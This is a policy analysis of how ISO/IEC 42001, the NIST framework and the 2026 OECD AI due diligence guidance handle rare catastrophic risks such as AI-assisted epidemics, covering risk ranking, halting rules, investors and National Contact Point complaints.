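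The auditor would not test the model or judge whether the company's criteria are strict enough, and nothing in the standard specifically requires the company to test for biological capabilities. Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore both get the certificate, if both have good records, even though only one releases its model. The first might hold its model back because it has a rule against releasing any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The second might go ahead because its rules allow such a release if there is a filter and a vice-president agrees.

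Clause 9.2 also creates a perverse incentive by requiring a company's internal auditors to check whether the management system conforms to the company's own requirements as well as the standard's. A developer that breaks its own strict rule even once has a nonconformity to explain, which it could have avoided by never adopting the rule, so a cautious compliance department might prefer to promise less.

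### The European objection

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have adopted the standard as *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). But they are writing separate standards to support the EU's AI Act, which imposes mandatory requirements on high-risk AI systems.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024) reported that the responsible European committee had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. The reason given, "the specificities of the European context", is vague. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Europe prefers to use international standards where it can, but the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

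The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, gives the clearest statement. It argues that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is about risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The standards' focus on risk to the organisation is therefore one of the stated reasons, but the Joint Research Centre is criticising international standards in general, and the Commission's specific comment on 42001 is vaguer.

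The complaint is only half right about 42001. Companies have to assess consequences for individuals and societies, and a note to clause 6.1.1 lets them define risk in terms of harm, as safety engineers do. The AI Act, as quoted by the OECD, also defines risk this way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But a regulator can hardly rely on a definition that companies are free to ignore. The Joint Research Centre's second argument, which seems stronger, is that standards for AI systems and products are needed to complement the existing ones for organisations. A company with an excellent management system can still sell a dangerous product, and the Act requires each high-risk system to comply before anyone uses it.

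The new CEN-CENELEC drafts are closer to product safety. Under *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, providers identify hazards, estimate and control the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and monitor whether the controls work. The companion draft on quality management, *prEN 18286* (2025), has one annex on estimating the effects on affected persons and another mapping its contents to 42001, which should spare companies certified to 42001 some duplicate work.

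The change may matter less for catastrophic risk than the dispute suggests. An epidemic is a risk to health, so a provider could not dismiss it on the grounds that it does not threaten the provider's own objectives. But the scope of prEN 18228 does not single out extreme harm, and providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, although the draft requires these criteria to be objective. The EU deals with the most capable models through separate duties.

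### The case for the standard

Some of these criticisms are about things the standard's drafters did not set out to do. ISO and IEC wrote one document for hospitals, banks, software companies and AI laboratories, and a threshold for pandemic deaths would have been irrelevant to nearly all of them. They also say that ISO/IEC 42001 avoids specific guidance on management processes so that companies can combine it with other frameworks. A general standard can outlast particular technologies, and this one leaves room for rules on catastrophic risk, though it contains none.

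A frontier developer could use that room to write its own limits on dangerous capabilities into its risk criteria, and auditors would then have to check whether it followed them. Its voluntary promise would get regular outside scrutiny, which is more than the NIST framework provides. This is probably the most valuable thing the standard could do about catastrophic risk, but it only works if the developer is willing to commit itself, includes the relevant models in the scope of the certificate, and resists the temptation to promise less.

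External audits are also good at catching neglect. A company may have failed to assess biological misuse because nobody was assigned to do it, and an auditor who asks for the assessment will expose the gap. But the company chooses and pays the certification body, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient.

Continual improvement can help prevent a disaster that a company could not learn from afterwards, because a nonconformity can occur without anyone being hurt. If staff skip a planned safety test before a release, the company has to deal with the consequences, consider whether to remove the cause, and look for similar failures elsewhere. Annex A also includes a channel for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends anonymity, protection from reprisals, and investigators with real powers. Unlike the whistleblower provision in NIST's Generative AI Profile, the guidance does not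 limit protection to people who can substantiate a specific danger, so an engineer with a vague but serious worry could use the channel. However, the company cannot learn from a danger that its process never identified, and an auditor may find every record in order despite the omission.

### The five tests applied to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has no named category or threshold for catastrophic risk. A company could define both, perhaps using the clause on impact scales in ISO/IEC 42005.

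The standard lets the company decide how to combine likelihood with consequences, so a low likelihood can offset extreme severity. It has no equivalent of the OECD's preference for severity in human rights cases, or of NIST's call to give the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no rule for when a company must stop developing or deploying a system. The closest provision is a control in Annex A that requires a company to make sure a system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment. The company writes these requirements itself. If a system fails the company's evaluation criteria, the guidance suggests reconsidering several things, including the performance requirements. The guidance also says that developing a system may turn out to be unfeasible, but it gives only a financial reason.

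The standard requires a realistic likelihood where applicable but does not explain how to estimate it. It also provides no method for assessing events that have never happened.

ISO/IEC 42001 meets the test of outside control better than the NIST framework does, but only partly. An independent auditor can check whether a certified company applies its risk tolerance, but the company sets that tolerance itself and can choose not to seek certification.

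## How the OECD guidance of 2026 joins due diligence to AI risk management

A multinational company that follows the NIST framework and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has two sets of procedures for AI risk. The due diligence that governments recommend under the OECD Guidelines would add a third. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* keeps the six steps of due diligence and identifies similar work in other standards for each step, so a company can reuse some of what it has already done.

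The guidance is voluntary, like the Guidelines. The OECD would like it to become a "common reference point" for AI risk-management frameworks in different countries, but warns companies not to rely on it as a blueprint for complying with the law.

### Origins

In 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles, which set out general values such as transparency, safety and accountability. Its more practical 2023 report, *Advancing Accountability in AI*, described the steps that many risk-management frameworks share. As the OECD now summarises them, an organisation defines the scope of the work and its criteria for judging risks, assesses the risks, treats them, and monitors the results. If the frameworks share these steps, work done for one should count towards another.

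The 2023 update of the Guidelines extended due diligence to technology, which gave the OECD a reason to include its own six steps in the comparison. In May 2024 ministers asked its Digital Policy Committee for practical guidance on the AI Principles. That committee oversaw the project with the Investment Committee, whose working party deals with business conduct. According to the OECD, the guidance builds on work by a group of more than 100 experts from governments, companies, unions and civil society. The two committees approved the text on 26 January 2026, and the OECD released it in February at the India AI Impact Summit.

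### The mapping tables

Each step opens with a table of related provisions in other documents. These include laws, such as the EU's AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act, and voluntary texts, such as the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. The tables also cover technical standards and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The table for the second step has 18 rows. The entries for NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 across all six steps are as follows:

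| Due diligence step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed in policies and management | Govern | Clauses 4 to 10; Annex A.2 and A.5.2 |
| 2. Identify and assess | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1 to 5 | Clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.4, 8.2 and 8.4; Annex A.5 |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | Map 1; Manage 1 to 4 | Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3; Annex A.5 and A.7 |
| 4. Track | Measure 1 and 4 | Clauses 8.1, 9 and 10; parts of Annex A.6 and A.8 |
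| 5. Communicate | Manage 4 | Clause 7.4; parts of Annex A.6 and A.8 |
| 6. Remedy | None | None |

The OECD cautions that a table of this kind "is not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the expectations may differ. A company with a 42001 certificate therefore cannot conclude that it has completed the first five steps. The OECD still believes that companies can meet many of its expectations by seriously applying other frameworks. But the tables don't show how much of a step each provision covers, so a company has to read both documents and work out what is left to do.

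The tables also omit two parts of NIST's Measure function. Measure 2 covers testing the AI system itself, and Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time, including risks that have no metrics yet. Both are important for a danger that has never occurred. The omission may be an oversight, since the OECD's practical examples do recommend reviewing test results, but a company that relied on the tables alone would miss some of NIST's most relevant advice.

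### One row in detail

In the second step, identifying and assessing harm, a company scans its business for areas of risk, studies the most significant ones in depth, works out how it is involved in each harm, and decides which to address first. Suppose the company with the laboratory assistant has already worked through NIST's Map function and clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001.

The company already has a description of the assistant's purpose and users from Map, along with an estimate of the likelihood and size of each impact. It also has written risk criteria from clause 6.1, a list of risks with a level for each, and a separate assessment of effects on individuals and societies. These documents cover most of the scan and a good part of the closer study. The OECD adds questions the company might not have asked, such as whether someone could steal the model before release, whether its own staff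 could misuse it, and whether two harmless AI systems could become dangerous when they interact.

The company will have less to show for the third task, which is to decide whether it would cause each harm, contribute to it, or only be linked to it through another company. The OECD expects the company to ask how the people who labelled its data were treated. NIST covers risks from a system's components, including its data, but a company can assess the data for errors without asking about the labellers. The OECD also expects the company to consider whether its own weak safeguards would mean it contributed to the harm if a customer misused the assistant.

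For the fourth task, the company will probably reuse the ranking it made under its own risk criteria. It should check whether that ranking still makes sense under the OECD's factors, which are the severity and likelihood of harm to others.

In the same table, the OECD still lists clause 5.8 of ISO/IEC 42005 under its heading from the final draft, "Actual and potential impacts". The mistake is small, but it shows how easily cross-references to 18 documents can go out of date.

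### The glossary

A glossary at the end of the guidance compares the frameworks' terms and states which meaning the guidance uses. Much of the comparison matches different terms for similar things. For example, what NIST calls "map" is roughly what ISO 31000 calls "scope" and the OECD calls "identify".

The entry on risk keeps the OECD's definition, which includes harm arising through business relationships. It also distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm occurs, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss in a laboratory would be a hazard, so a company has a reason to record it.

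The entry on treating risk is less satisfactory. The OECD notes that NIST allows companies to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and finds NIST's approach generally consistent with due diligence. But the OECD's own definition of "treat" covers only ceasing, preventing and mitigating, with no explanation for leaving out transfer and acceptance. Insurance against lawsuits, for example, transfers a company's financial risk but leaves the people the company might injure as exposed as before. Acceptance is harder to rule out, because the OECD concedes that companies cannot deal with everything at once. The glossary would have been a good place to say when, if ever, a company may knowingly leave other people exposed to a serious danger.

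### What due diligence adds

The OECD argues that its approach closes gaps in other frameworks, particularly on stakeholder engagement and remedy. It says the main difference in terminology is the explicit attention to business relationships.

An example in the guidance shows what business relationships add. A developer sells software that monitors workers' emails and flags negative remarks about their employer. One customer has a record of unlawful union-busting and uses the software to find and dismiss organisers. The OECD considers that the developer contributed to the harm, because the intended use was likely to cause it, the safeguards were too weak, and the customer's record was a warning. A university obtains the same software to study productivity but secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. Here the developer did not substantially facilitate the harm, because neither the stated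 purpose nor the customer gave cause for alarm.

So a developer's responsibility depends partly on what it could have learned about its customers. This is a reason to check who is buying the laboratory assistant and why. The OECD also expects a developer to use its leverage after the sale, for instance by withholding updates, technical support or access to servers. That can work well when the model runs on the developer's own machines, but not when customers have downloaded it.

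Under the OECD guidance, engagement with stakeholders should be two-way and in good faith, and people should be able to give their views before a company makes major decisions that may affect them. Workers and trade unions appear throughout the guidance, both as people whom AI may harm and as participants in due diligence. The OECD admits that a company with hundreds of AI systems may not be able to consult people about each one, and that consultation on a specific product may be practical only in certain high-risk contexts. Consultation is also harder because AI is developed quickly and many of the people affected know little about it.

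The tables differ most on remedy. Only seven documents appear beside the sixth step, and NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the G7 code are not among them. NIST does recommend plans for responding to incidents, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to correct their failures, but these provisions are mainly about getting the system or the process working again. The OECD wants the company to restore the harmed person, as far as possible, to the situation they would have been in without the harm. Depending on the case, this could mean compensation, medical care, an apology or a change of policy to prevent a repeat.

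However, an empty cell in the table does not necessarily mean that a framework has nothing on that step. The OECD mentions "access to remedies" in the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI, but lists it under the third step and leaves the method out of the sixth, which covers remediation.

### Three groups of companies

The guidance addresses companies along the whole chain that produces and uses AI, and the OECD sorts them by what they do.

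Group 1 supplies the inputs. It includes firms that collect and label data, write code for others to use, make chips or rent out computing power. It also includes banks, venture capital funds and others that provide money. The guidance excludes raw material mining and hardware component manufacturing because the OECD covers them elsewhere.

Companies in Group 2 design, build, test, deploy or operate AI systems. The group can include companies that adapt someone else's model for their own purposes and companies that distribute open-source software. Most of the guidance's practical examples are for this group.

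Group 3 consists of companies that use AI in their operations, products or services, as a hospital or a car manufacturer might. They weigh harms from AI against all the other harms in their business, so a clothing retailer with a simple chatbot could reasonably spend more effort on conditions in its factories. The terms may confuse readers of the EU's AI Act, because what the Act calls a "deployer" is closer to the OECD's user.

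The groups overlap, and a large technology company that makes chips, trains models and uses them in its own offices belongs to all three. Small companies have the same responsibilities, but the OECD expects simpler procedures from them and encourages them to pool resources.

Including investors is one of the more ambitious parts of this scheme. Venture capital for AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, according to the OECD. In 2025 AI received 61% of all venture capital, as Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues (2026) report in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* Developers would find it hard to ignore investors who insisted on better risk management.

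### An investor in a frontier developer

Suppose a pension fund owns a stake in a frontier developer, a company that builds some of the most capable AI models. The fund belongs to Group 1, and the developer is one of its business relationships.

The fund first finds out what kinds of system the developer is building. The OECD's list of potentially high-risk uses, drawn from other frameworks, includes those that lower the barriers to biological weapons. A highly capable general-purpose model could well qualify, so the fund should approach the developer directly. It should ask which standards the developer has committed to, which significant risks it has found, how it decides what to address first, and what it has done so far. If the developer does not give enough detail, the fund can consult academic studies, reports by campaign groups or firms that rate AI safety, while still pressing for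 disclosure.

The fund then considers its own involvement. If the model harmed people, the fund would normally be linked to the harm through the developer without having contributed to it. But the OECD stresses that this can change. In one of its examples, a company buys medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling them. If the company keeps buying and does nothing about the harm, it may in time become a contributor. By the same reasoning, a fund that kept financing a reckless developer without objecting could become a contributor too.

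The fund's main tool is leverage. It can raise concerns in private, coordinate with other investors, file shareholder resolutions and vote against directors. Early investors often have the most influence because they help to shape a company's plans. Some evidence suggests that this pressure has an effect. Since 2022, a coalition of investors has asked 44 technology companies to publish AI principles, and the OECD reports that this helped push 14 more companies to announce some. However, publishing principles requires little of a company, and an investor who asked a developer to delay a profitable model would meet far more resistance.

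Selling the stake is a last resort. The fund may consider it when its efforts have failed, when it sees no feasible way to reduce the risk, or when the harm is severe enough. The OECD often prefers investors and customers to stay if there is a realistic prospect of improvement, and it asks them to consider the damage that leaving might do. If the developer is sought after, a sale may mainly transfer the votes to a less scrupulous investor. But the threat to sell is part of the fund's leverage, and it has little effect if the developer knows the fund will never sell. Some funds must track a market index and cannot sell at all. When a company cannot leave a relationship, the OECD recommends that it keep monitoring, revisit the decision if circumstances change, and consider explaining publicly why it has stayed.

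A badly planned exit can lead to a complaint. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) describes how the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor sold its subsidiary in Myanmar to a Lebanese investment group. A complaint on behalf of 474 civil society organisations followed. In December 2025 Norway's National Contact Point found that Telenor's human rights due diligence had been insufficient and that the company should take an active role in remedy. Telenor owned and ran the business, so it had greater responsibilities than a fund with a small stake would, but a sale may not end an investor's responsibilities either.

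### Control points

The pension fund probably also owns shares in dozens of companies that use the developer's model. Investigating all of them would take a large staff. The OECD suggests concentrating instead on "control points", which are companies that are few in number, have links to many others, and already face audits and regulation or soon will. Gold refiners are an example from another industry. So much gold passes through them that a jeweller can learn more by checking a refiner than by visiting every mine. In AI, the OECD thinks some chip makers, developers of foundation models (large models on which others build products) and very large online platforms may qualify.

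If the fund establishes that a control point carries out due diligence, the OECD says this "provides some comfort" that someone has identified and dealt with the risks. The fund does not then need to examine every other company in detail. This is sensible for many harms. If a model reveals private information from its training data, for instance, the developer is best placed to find and fix the problem, and forty separate inquiries by its customers would mostly get the same answer.

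This approach is weak because the fund checks whether the developer has a process but does not repeat the assessment. Suppose the developer has judged an engineered epidemic to be very unlikely and ranked it below copyright disputes and biased answers. It has written down its criteria, consulted outsiders and published a summary. The fund sees a credible process and is satisfied, as are the companies that build on the model, which rely on the same summary. All of them now depend on a single ranking, made by the company with the most to lose from a delayed release. If that ranking is wrong, the later checks are unlikely to reveal it because they all start from the developer's account.

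A determined fund can avoid this. The OECD tells it to ask for the developer's criteria, and it can also ask how the developer treats harms that are very unlikely and very severe. It could then hire specialists to examine the answer. A pension fund invested across the whole economy has good reason to do so, because an epidemic would damage nearly everything it owns, while the developer stands to gain more directly from an early release.

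But few investors are ready for such a conversation. Caira and colleagues found that investors often lack the data, tools and experience to judge whether an AI company is trustworthy, and that many struggle to tell companies that manage risks well from those that only promise to. The audits and regulation that the OECD relies on also vary by country. Its examples are all EU laws, so a control point outside the EU may provide less assurance.

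### Reactions

OECD Watch, an international network of civil society organisations that follows the Guidelines, was disappointed with the guidance. It had campaigned with trade unions for two years for the strongest possible text, and it sees the lack of a full list of AI's harms to people and the environment as a serious gap. It also criticises the OECD for not discussing repressive governments as users of AI, and for only hinting at the weaknesses of other standards on engagement and remedy. It still considers the guidance useful and recommends that campaigners cite it in complaints and policy debates.

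The OECD left out such a list deliberately. It calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and wants the guidance to remain valid as knowledge of AI risks develops. That is reasonable for a technology that changes so quickly, though the OECD could have published a list separately and updated it. Without a list, a company has to choose its own priorities and may overlook risks it would rather not find. But the list that OECD Watch wanted would not necessarily have helped with catastrophic risk. The network names human rights, workers' rights, the environment, competition and "other societal harms", and does not mention mass death.

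Trade unions and employers both contributed to the drafting through their official advisory bodies at the OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee and Business at OECD. The OECD credits both with significant feedback, but this does not mean that either got what it wanted. The guidance's frequent references to workers and unions suit the unions' priorities, and employers will probably welcome its emphasis on proportionate effort, commercial confidentiality and innovation.

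Governments have been more enthusiastic, which is to be expected because they negotiated the text. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI blog, reports that all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. An Australian government notice describes it as the most comprehensive guidance on AI risk management available. It is broad, but referring to other documents is an easier way to achieve breadth than settling the questions they leave open. *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by NOVA BHRE, a research centre at a Portuguese law school, calls the guidance a useful tool for companies looking for a framework.

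### The online tool

The OECD plans to supplement the guidance with an online tool that compares national frameworks and helps companies understand particular risks. The Australian notice about the guidance gave the launch date as the week of 29 June to 3 July 2026, the fiftieth anniversary of the Guidelines.

There is no clear sign that the tool has appeared. The menu on the OECD's AI website, as shown with the October post by Caira and colleagues, lists a policy toolkit, a catalogue of tools and metrics, and an AI incident monitor, but nothing on due diligence. The OECD might have put the tool on another of its sites, so this does not prove it missed the date.

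Any delay to the online tool would matter because the OECD intends to use it to fill gaps in the guidance. OECD Watch expects the tool to include worked cases on specific risks and types of company, and plans to press for the leading risks to be covered first. A case on biological misuse of a frontier model would help companies much more than the current text does.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

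A complaint that a company has ignored the guidance would go to a National Contact Point. These offices now exist in 52 countries and can use the AI guidance to help interpret the Guidelines. They received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. Thirteen were about the information and communication sector, which the OECD says includes social media and AI companies. The OECD expects the offices' role in AI cases to develop further now that the guidance exists.

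No complaint against a frontier developer appears to be public yet. One could exist unnoticed, because the offices sometimes withhold the parties' names, as the Australian National Contact Point did in its *Final Statement* (2026) on an employment dispute in the Philippines. The statement's annex on AI is about people who use chatbots to write their submissions, and suggests that they confirm they have checked every word.

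The closest precedent concerns Uber, which used algorithms to manage its drivers. In 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office about the company. Four years later, in May 2025, the office concluded that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three respects. One was its practice of blocking drivers from the app, where the office cited the risks of algorithmic decisions and allegations of racial bias.

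An AI safety group could similarly complain that a developer's due diligence neglects the risk of an epidemic. The topic would not be unusual, since the general provisions on due diligence were the most common subject of complaints in 2025. The group could also complain about a developer based in a country that has not signed up to the Guidelines, provided the developer operates in one that has. France's office, for example, took up a complaint about the fashion retailer Shein.

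The group would first have difficulty getting evidence. The Australian National Contact Point considers, among other things, whether an issue is "material" and "substantiated" and whether it is linked to the company's activities. Other offices apply similar criteria. But the developer holds the test results and risk ratings that would best support the complaint, so the group might have to rely on published safety reports or a whistleblower.

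Delay would be another problem. The cases that the offices concluded in 2025 had taken 29 months on average, against a target of 12 to 14, and a developer could replace its model several times in that period. The offices also cannot enforce their recommendations. The OECD counted six follow-up reviews in 2025. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of them and none in another two, and the office reached no conclusion in the remaining two. A finding against a developer could still be useful to its investors, who could compare this independent judgment with the developer's own account of its risks.

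## Where the OECD guidance leaves rare but catastrophic risks

The OECD guidance has no specific rule for what a developer should do about the risk of an epidemic. To decide whether a developer had neglected that risk, a National Contact Point would have to rely on general advice about ranking risks, a sentence about when to halt, and the other texts that the OECD wants companies to read alongside the guidance.

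### How companies rank risks

The OECD tells companies to start with the most significant risks. It bases significance on likelihood and severity but does not specify how to combine them. One developer might multiply a likelihood score by a severity score while another decides the order in a meeting, so they could set different priorities from the same facts.

The OECD discusses a system that has one very severe but less likely risk and another that is very likely but less severe. The developer should be able to show that it is considering and monitoring both, and that it has processes to respond to the risk it "considers most significant at that time". This leaves the choice to the developer, which is reasonable for most pairs of risks. A bank, for example, may have to choose between fixing frequent small errors in its credit scores and guarding against a rare leak of all its customers'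 data, and its staff will know better than the OECD which would do more damage. It is harder to see why a developer should have the same freedom when the rare event is an epidemic.

To help companies judge, the OECD gives examples for each factor:

| Factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Scale | An AI system helps determine the length of criminal sentences; someone generates explicit images of a person to harass and blackmail them; a system tracks the daily movements of a target group |
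| Scope | Data centres use too much water where local supplies are at risk; biased recommendations lead a welfare service to cancel aid for thousands of families |
| Irremediability | A chatbot recommends that a user harm themselves or others |
| Likelihood, probability or foreseeability | Numerous reports of bad actors misusing similar systems; 20% of a chatbot's users report violent content |

The largest number of victims in the table is "thousands of families", and the only example of irremediable harm involves a single chatbot user. The OECD does not present these as upper limits, so a company can treat millions of deaths as far more severe. But examples influence how people set their scales. The OECD suggests sorting severity into low, medium and high, and a company that based its scale on the table might rate thousands of families losing welfare payments as high. An epidemic would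 then get the same rating, because high is the top rating.

Both examples of likely harm depend on reports of past events. The word "foreseeability" in the OECD's heading could cover unprecedented events, since people can foresee them, but the OECD gives no example of one.

### Advice that suits extreme risks

Some of the guidance does fit catastrophic risk. The OECD's examples of high-risk uses start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, ahead of transport, exam scoring and credit decisions, though it does not say whether the order matters. It notes that AI can lower the barriers to developing or acquiring weapons, and that companies should consider dual use. Every use on the list calls for closer study, whether it involves software for sorting CVs or a model with knowledge of virology. The list therefore makes a company more likely to notice a catastrophic risk, but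 the guidance does not call for treating that risk differently afterwards.

The OECD suggests that developers consider training a smaller or weaker model if they are not confident they can train a safe one at the planned scale. This is one of the few places where the OECD considers limiting a model's capabilities before anyone has used it. The OECD also recommends securing model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model) and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. It suggests releasing a system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges.

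If something goes wrong after release, the developer can suspend the system temporarily or permanently. The OECD wants a "high bar" for bringing back a model that is demonstrably capable of causing harm, with extensive testing and ideally some outside involvement. If no fix is good enough, the developer might retire the model or work with governments and competitors on an industry-wide response. Before release, the developer could also draw up a plan that sets out the scenarios in which it would intervene, who would decide, and how binding the plan is. The company with the laboratory assistant could use such a plan to commit to withdrawing the assistant if testers found that it helped novices grow dangerous viruses, but it would have to come up with that stopping rule itself.

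Some of these ideas come from research on the most capable systems. The OECD cites a survey of experts on the safety of artificial general intelligence and a paper on responding to incidents with frontier models. For four of the six steps, its mapping tables also refer to the EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The guidance has plenty for a developer already worried about catastrophe to use, but less for one that is not. The OECD presents these measures as practical examples, warns that not all will suit every situation, and does not tie any of them to a particular level of danger.

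### Company thresholds and missing terms

Under the OECD's "risk-agnostic" approach, companies choose their own priorities and risk-tolerance thresholds. The thresholds help them sort risks and decide how to respond, and the OECD sets no minimum standard for them. In the OECD's example, crossing a threshold might trigger deeper due diligence, which means more investigation but not necessarily a pause in the meantime.

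The OECD adds that due diligence is "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". This suits a data centre's water use, which can be cut a little every year, better than it suits an epidemic, because safeguards that a developer improves the year after come too late to prevent it.

The OECD guidance does not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential", even in its foreword, glossary or notes. "Systemic" appears once, in the table entry for the EU duties, and "systemically" once, in advice on business relationships. A word search is weak evidence on its own, since the entry on weapons covers potentially catastrophic uses without any of these words. But it does confirm that the guidance has no general term for the largest harms.

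The OECD had already drafted suitable terms. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) contains draft definitions of a serious AI incident, an AI disaster and a serious AI hazard, as well as of ordinary incidents and hazards. The 2026 glossary includes only the ordinary incident and hazard, so a minor injury and an epidemic are both simply "incidents". The drafts would have solved only part of the problem, because "disaster" covers only harm that has occurred. A possible disaster would still be labelled a "serious hazard", along with less severe dangers.

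### The two halting sentences

The clearest difference from another framework is in the sentence on when to halt. The OECD's wording closely follows NIST's, though it does not cite NIST at that point:

| Element | NIST, 2023 | OECD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General condition | A system "presents unacceptable negative risk levels" | None |
| Imminent harm | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | "significant adverse impacts are imminent" |
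| Harm under way | "severe harms are actually occurring" | "severe harms are actually occurring" |
| Catastrophic risk | "catastrophic risks are present" | None |
| Instruction | Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" | "it is important to cease" both "in a responsible manner" |
| Duration | "until risks can be sufficiently managed" | "until risks can be sufficiently managed" |

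The OECD does not explain why its version has no trigger for catastrophic risk. Its version also omits NIST's general condition, and that omission may be just as important. NIST gives its three triggers only as examples, so a company could recognise a fourth, whereas the OECD's two triggers are the whole condition.

The difference would matter to the company with the laboratory assistant, whose testers found that the product sometimes helps novices with a dangerous virus. Under NIST's sentence, the safety team can argue that a catastrophic risk is present. The OECD's sentence would be harder to use, because no severe harm is occurring and, if nobody knows of a planned attack, the team would struggle to show that an epidemic is imminent. Even if the company were to publish the model's weights tomorrow, only the release would be imminent, because an attack might follow years later or never.

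In practice, the gap is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because NIST leaves its terms for managers to interpret. The OECD's sentence is also easier to find, because it is seventh in a list of ten suggestions for responsible deployment, whereas NIST's is in an introductory section. But a group making a complaint needs a standard to measure the company against. A group worried about an epidemic could quote NIST's third trigger directly, but would have to stretch the meaning of "imminent" to use the OECD's sentence.

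### The argument about ranking

Critics could use the OECD's advice on ranking to argue that a company can follow the guidance and still neglect a catastrophic risk. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A company ranks risks by significance, which combines likelihood and severity.
2. Nothing in the guidance makes severity count for more than likelihood, even when the harm would be vast and permanent.
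3. A catastrophe without precedent usually looks unlikely, because nobody has reported one.
4. A company can therefore rank it in good faith below a milder harm that happens often.
5. While the company deals with the milder harm, it need only consider and monitor the catastrophic risk.
6. The catastrophe may happen before monitoring gives the company any reason to change the order.
7. So a company can follow the guidance and do nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

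The guidance itself defines significance, and that definition is hard to dispute. Whether the catastrophe looks unlikely depends on the case. The OECD recommends reviewing test results and consulting specialists, so a developer does not have to wait for reports of harm. If novices with the laboratory assistant succeed much more often than novices without it, the company can hardly call the danger far-fetched. Tests help less when people disagree about what the results would mean, as they do about loss of control.

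A company might also rank the catastrophe first despite its low likelihood, for instance by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. The OECD allows this but does not require it.

The claim that the company need only monitor is the most open to challenge. The OECD says ranking is relevant when a company cannot address everything at once. A large developer can filter dangerous requests and correct biased answers in the same month, so a lower rank need not mean neglect. This argument works well for cheap measures but less well for expensive ones, such as postponing a release or training a smaller model. Those compete with the company's other plans, and someone will ask why a remote danger should come first.

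The phrase "at that time" implies that the order of priority should change with the evidence. The OECD also tells companies to look for risks they overlooked and for known risks that are "no longer acceptable". This could keep developers from acting too late if a model's abilities grow gradually and they test it often, but it would fail if the first clear sign of danger were the attack itself.

The argument shows that the guidance allows developers to neglect catastrophic risks, but not that it encourages them to. A cautious developer could give these risks top priority and still follow the guidance in full, though cautious developers are not the ones that most need guidance. The argument also considers only the 2026 text, and the documents behind that text give more weight to severity.

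### Severity first

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, rank impacts differently. Under Principle 24, a company that has to set priorities should first prevent and mitigate the human rights impacts that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable, and likelihood is not a factor. The official commentary, available in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, applies this rule where there is no specific legal guidance, so a law could still set a different order.

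The United Nations' interpretive guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) says that standard risk management treats probability as a primary factor alongside severity when harm has not yet happened. For human rights, however, low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe impact less priority. Severity "must be the dominant factor", and whether the harm is reversible should be a key consideration in any decision to delay. The guide gives effects on the right to life as an example of harm whose severity may be self-evident, and an epidemic would clearly have such effects.

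The OECD's 2018 manual has a similar rule for human rights, though its power facility example says only that measures to prevent loss of life "may" come first. The OECD's 2026 guidance cites this manual for its definition of significance but leaves out the human rights rule. Its glossary refers to Principle 24 when describing the UN principles as aligned with the OECD's own texts. But the mapping table for identifying and ranking harm lists only Principles 17 and 18, so a company following the table would not be directed to Principle 24, which covers severity.

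The terminology makes the difference easy to overlook. Karmel, whom Board Agenda quotes on the 2018 manual, regretted that the OECD ranked risks by "significance" when UN guidance had already introduced "salience". The OECD now treats the two words as equivalent, so a reader who knows the UN principles might assume that the OECD also adopted the UN's rule about severity.

A complainant could still rely on that rule. The OECD says companies should use the AI guidance together with the Guidelines and the 2018 manual, and claims that all three are consistent with the UN principles. If so, a developer should not be able to dismiss the risk of an epidemic just because it is unlikely. This is probably the best argument for a group that wants to bring a complaint about catastrophic risk to a National Contact Point.

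Putting severity first also has problems. Taken literally, it would rank any imagined scenario that ends in mass death above harm that people are suffering now. The UN's wording partly avoids this because only low probability "alone" is ruled out as a reason to lower a risk's priority. A company could still lower it for other reasons, such as the lack of any measure that would help. But the UN does not say when a probability is too small to consider. It also tells companies to move on once they have addressed the most severe impacts. A developer can never reduce the risk of an epidemic to zero, so it has to decide when it has done enough, which again requires a risk tolerance. Giving a danger top priority also does not require a company to halt anything.

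The UN has a stricter rule for gross human rights abuses, such as genocide or slavery. Companies should treat the risk of contributing to them as a matter of legal compliance and always give it priority. The UN mentions companies that faced charges of complicity for allegedly supplying chemicals used in genocide. A developer that sold a capable model to a government planning mass killings would be in a similar position. But legal complicity usually requires knowing assistance, and a developer whose filters failed to stop an anonymous attacker did not knowingly help. An accidental loss of control fits the category even less well.

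### The precaution clause

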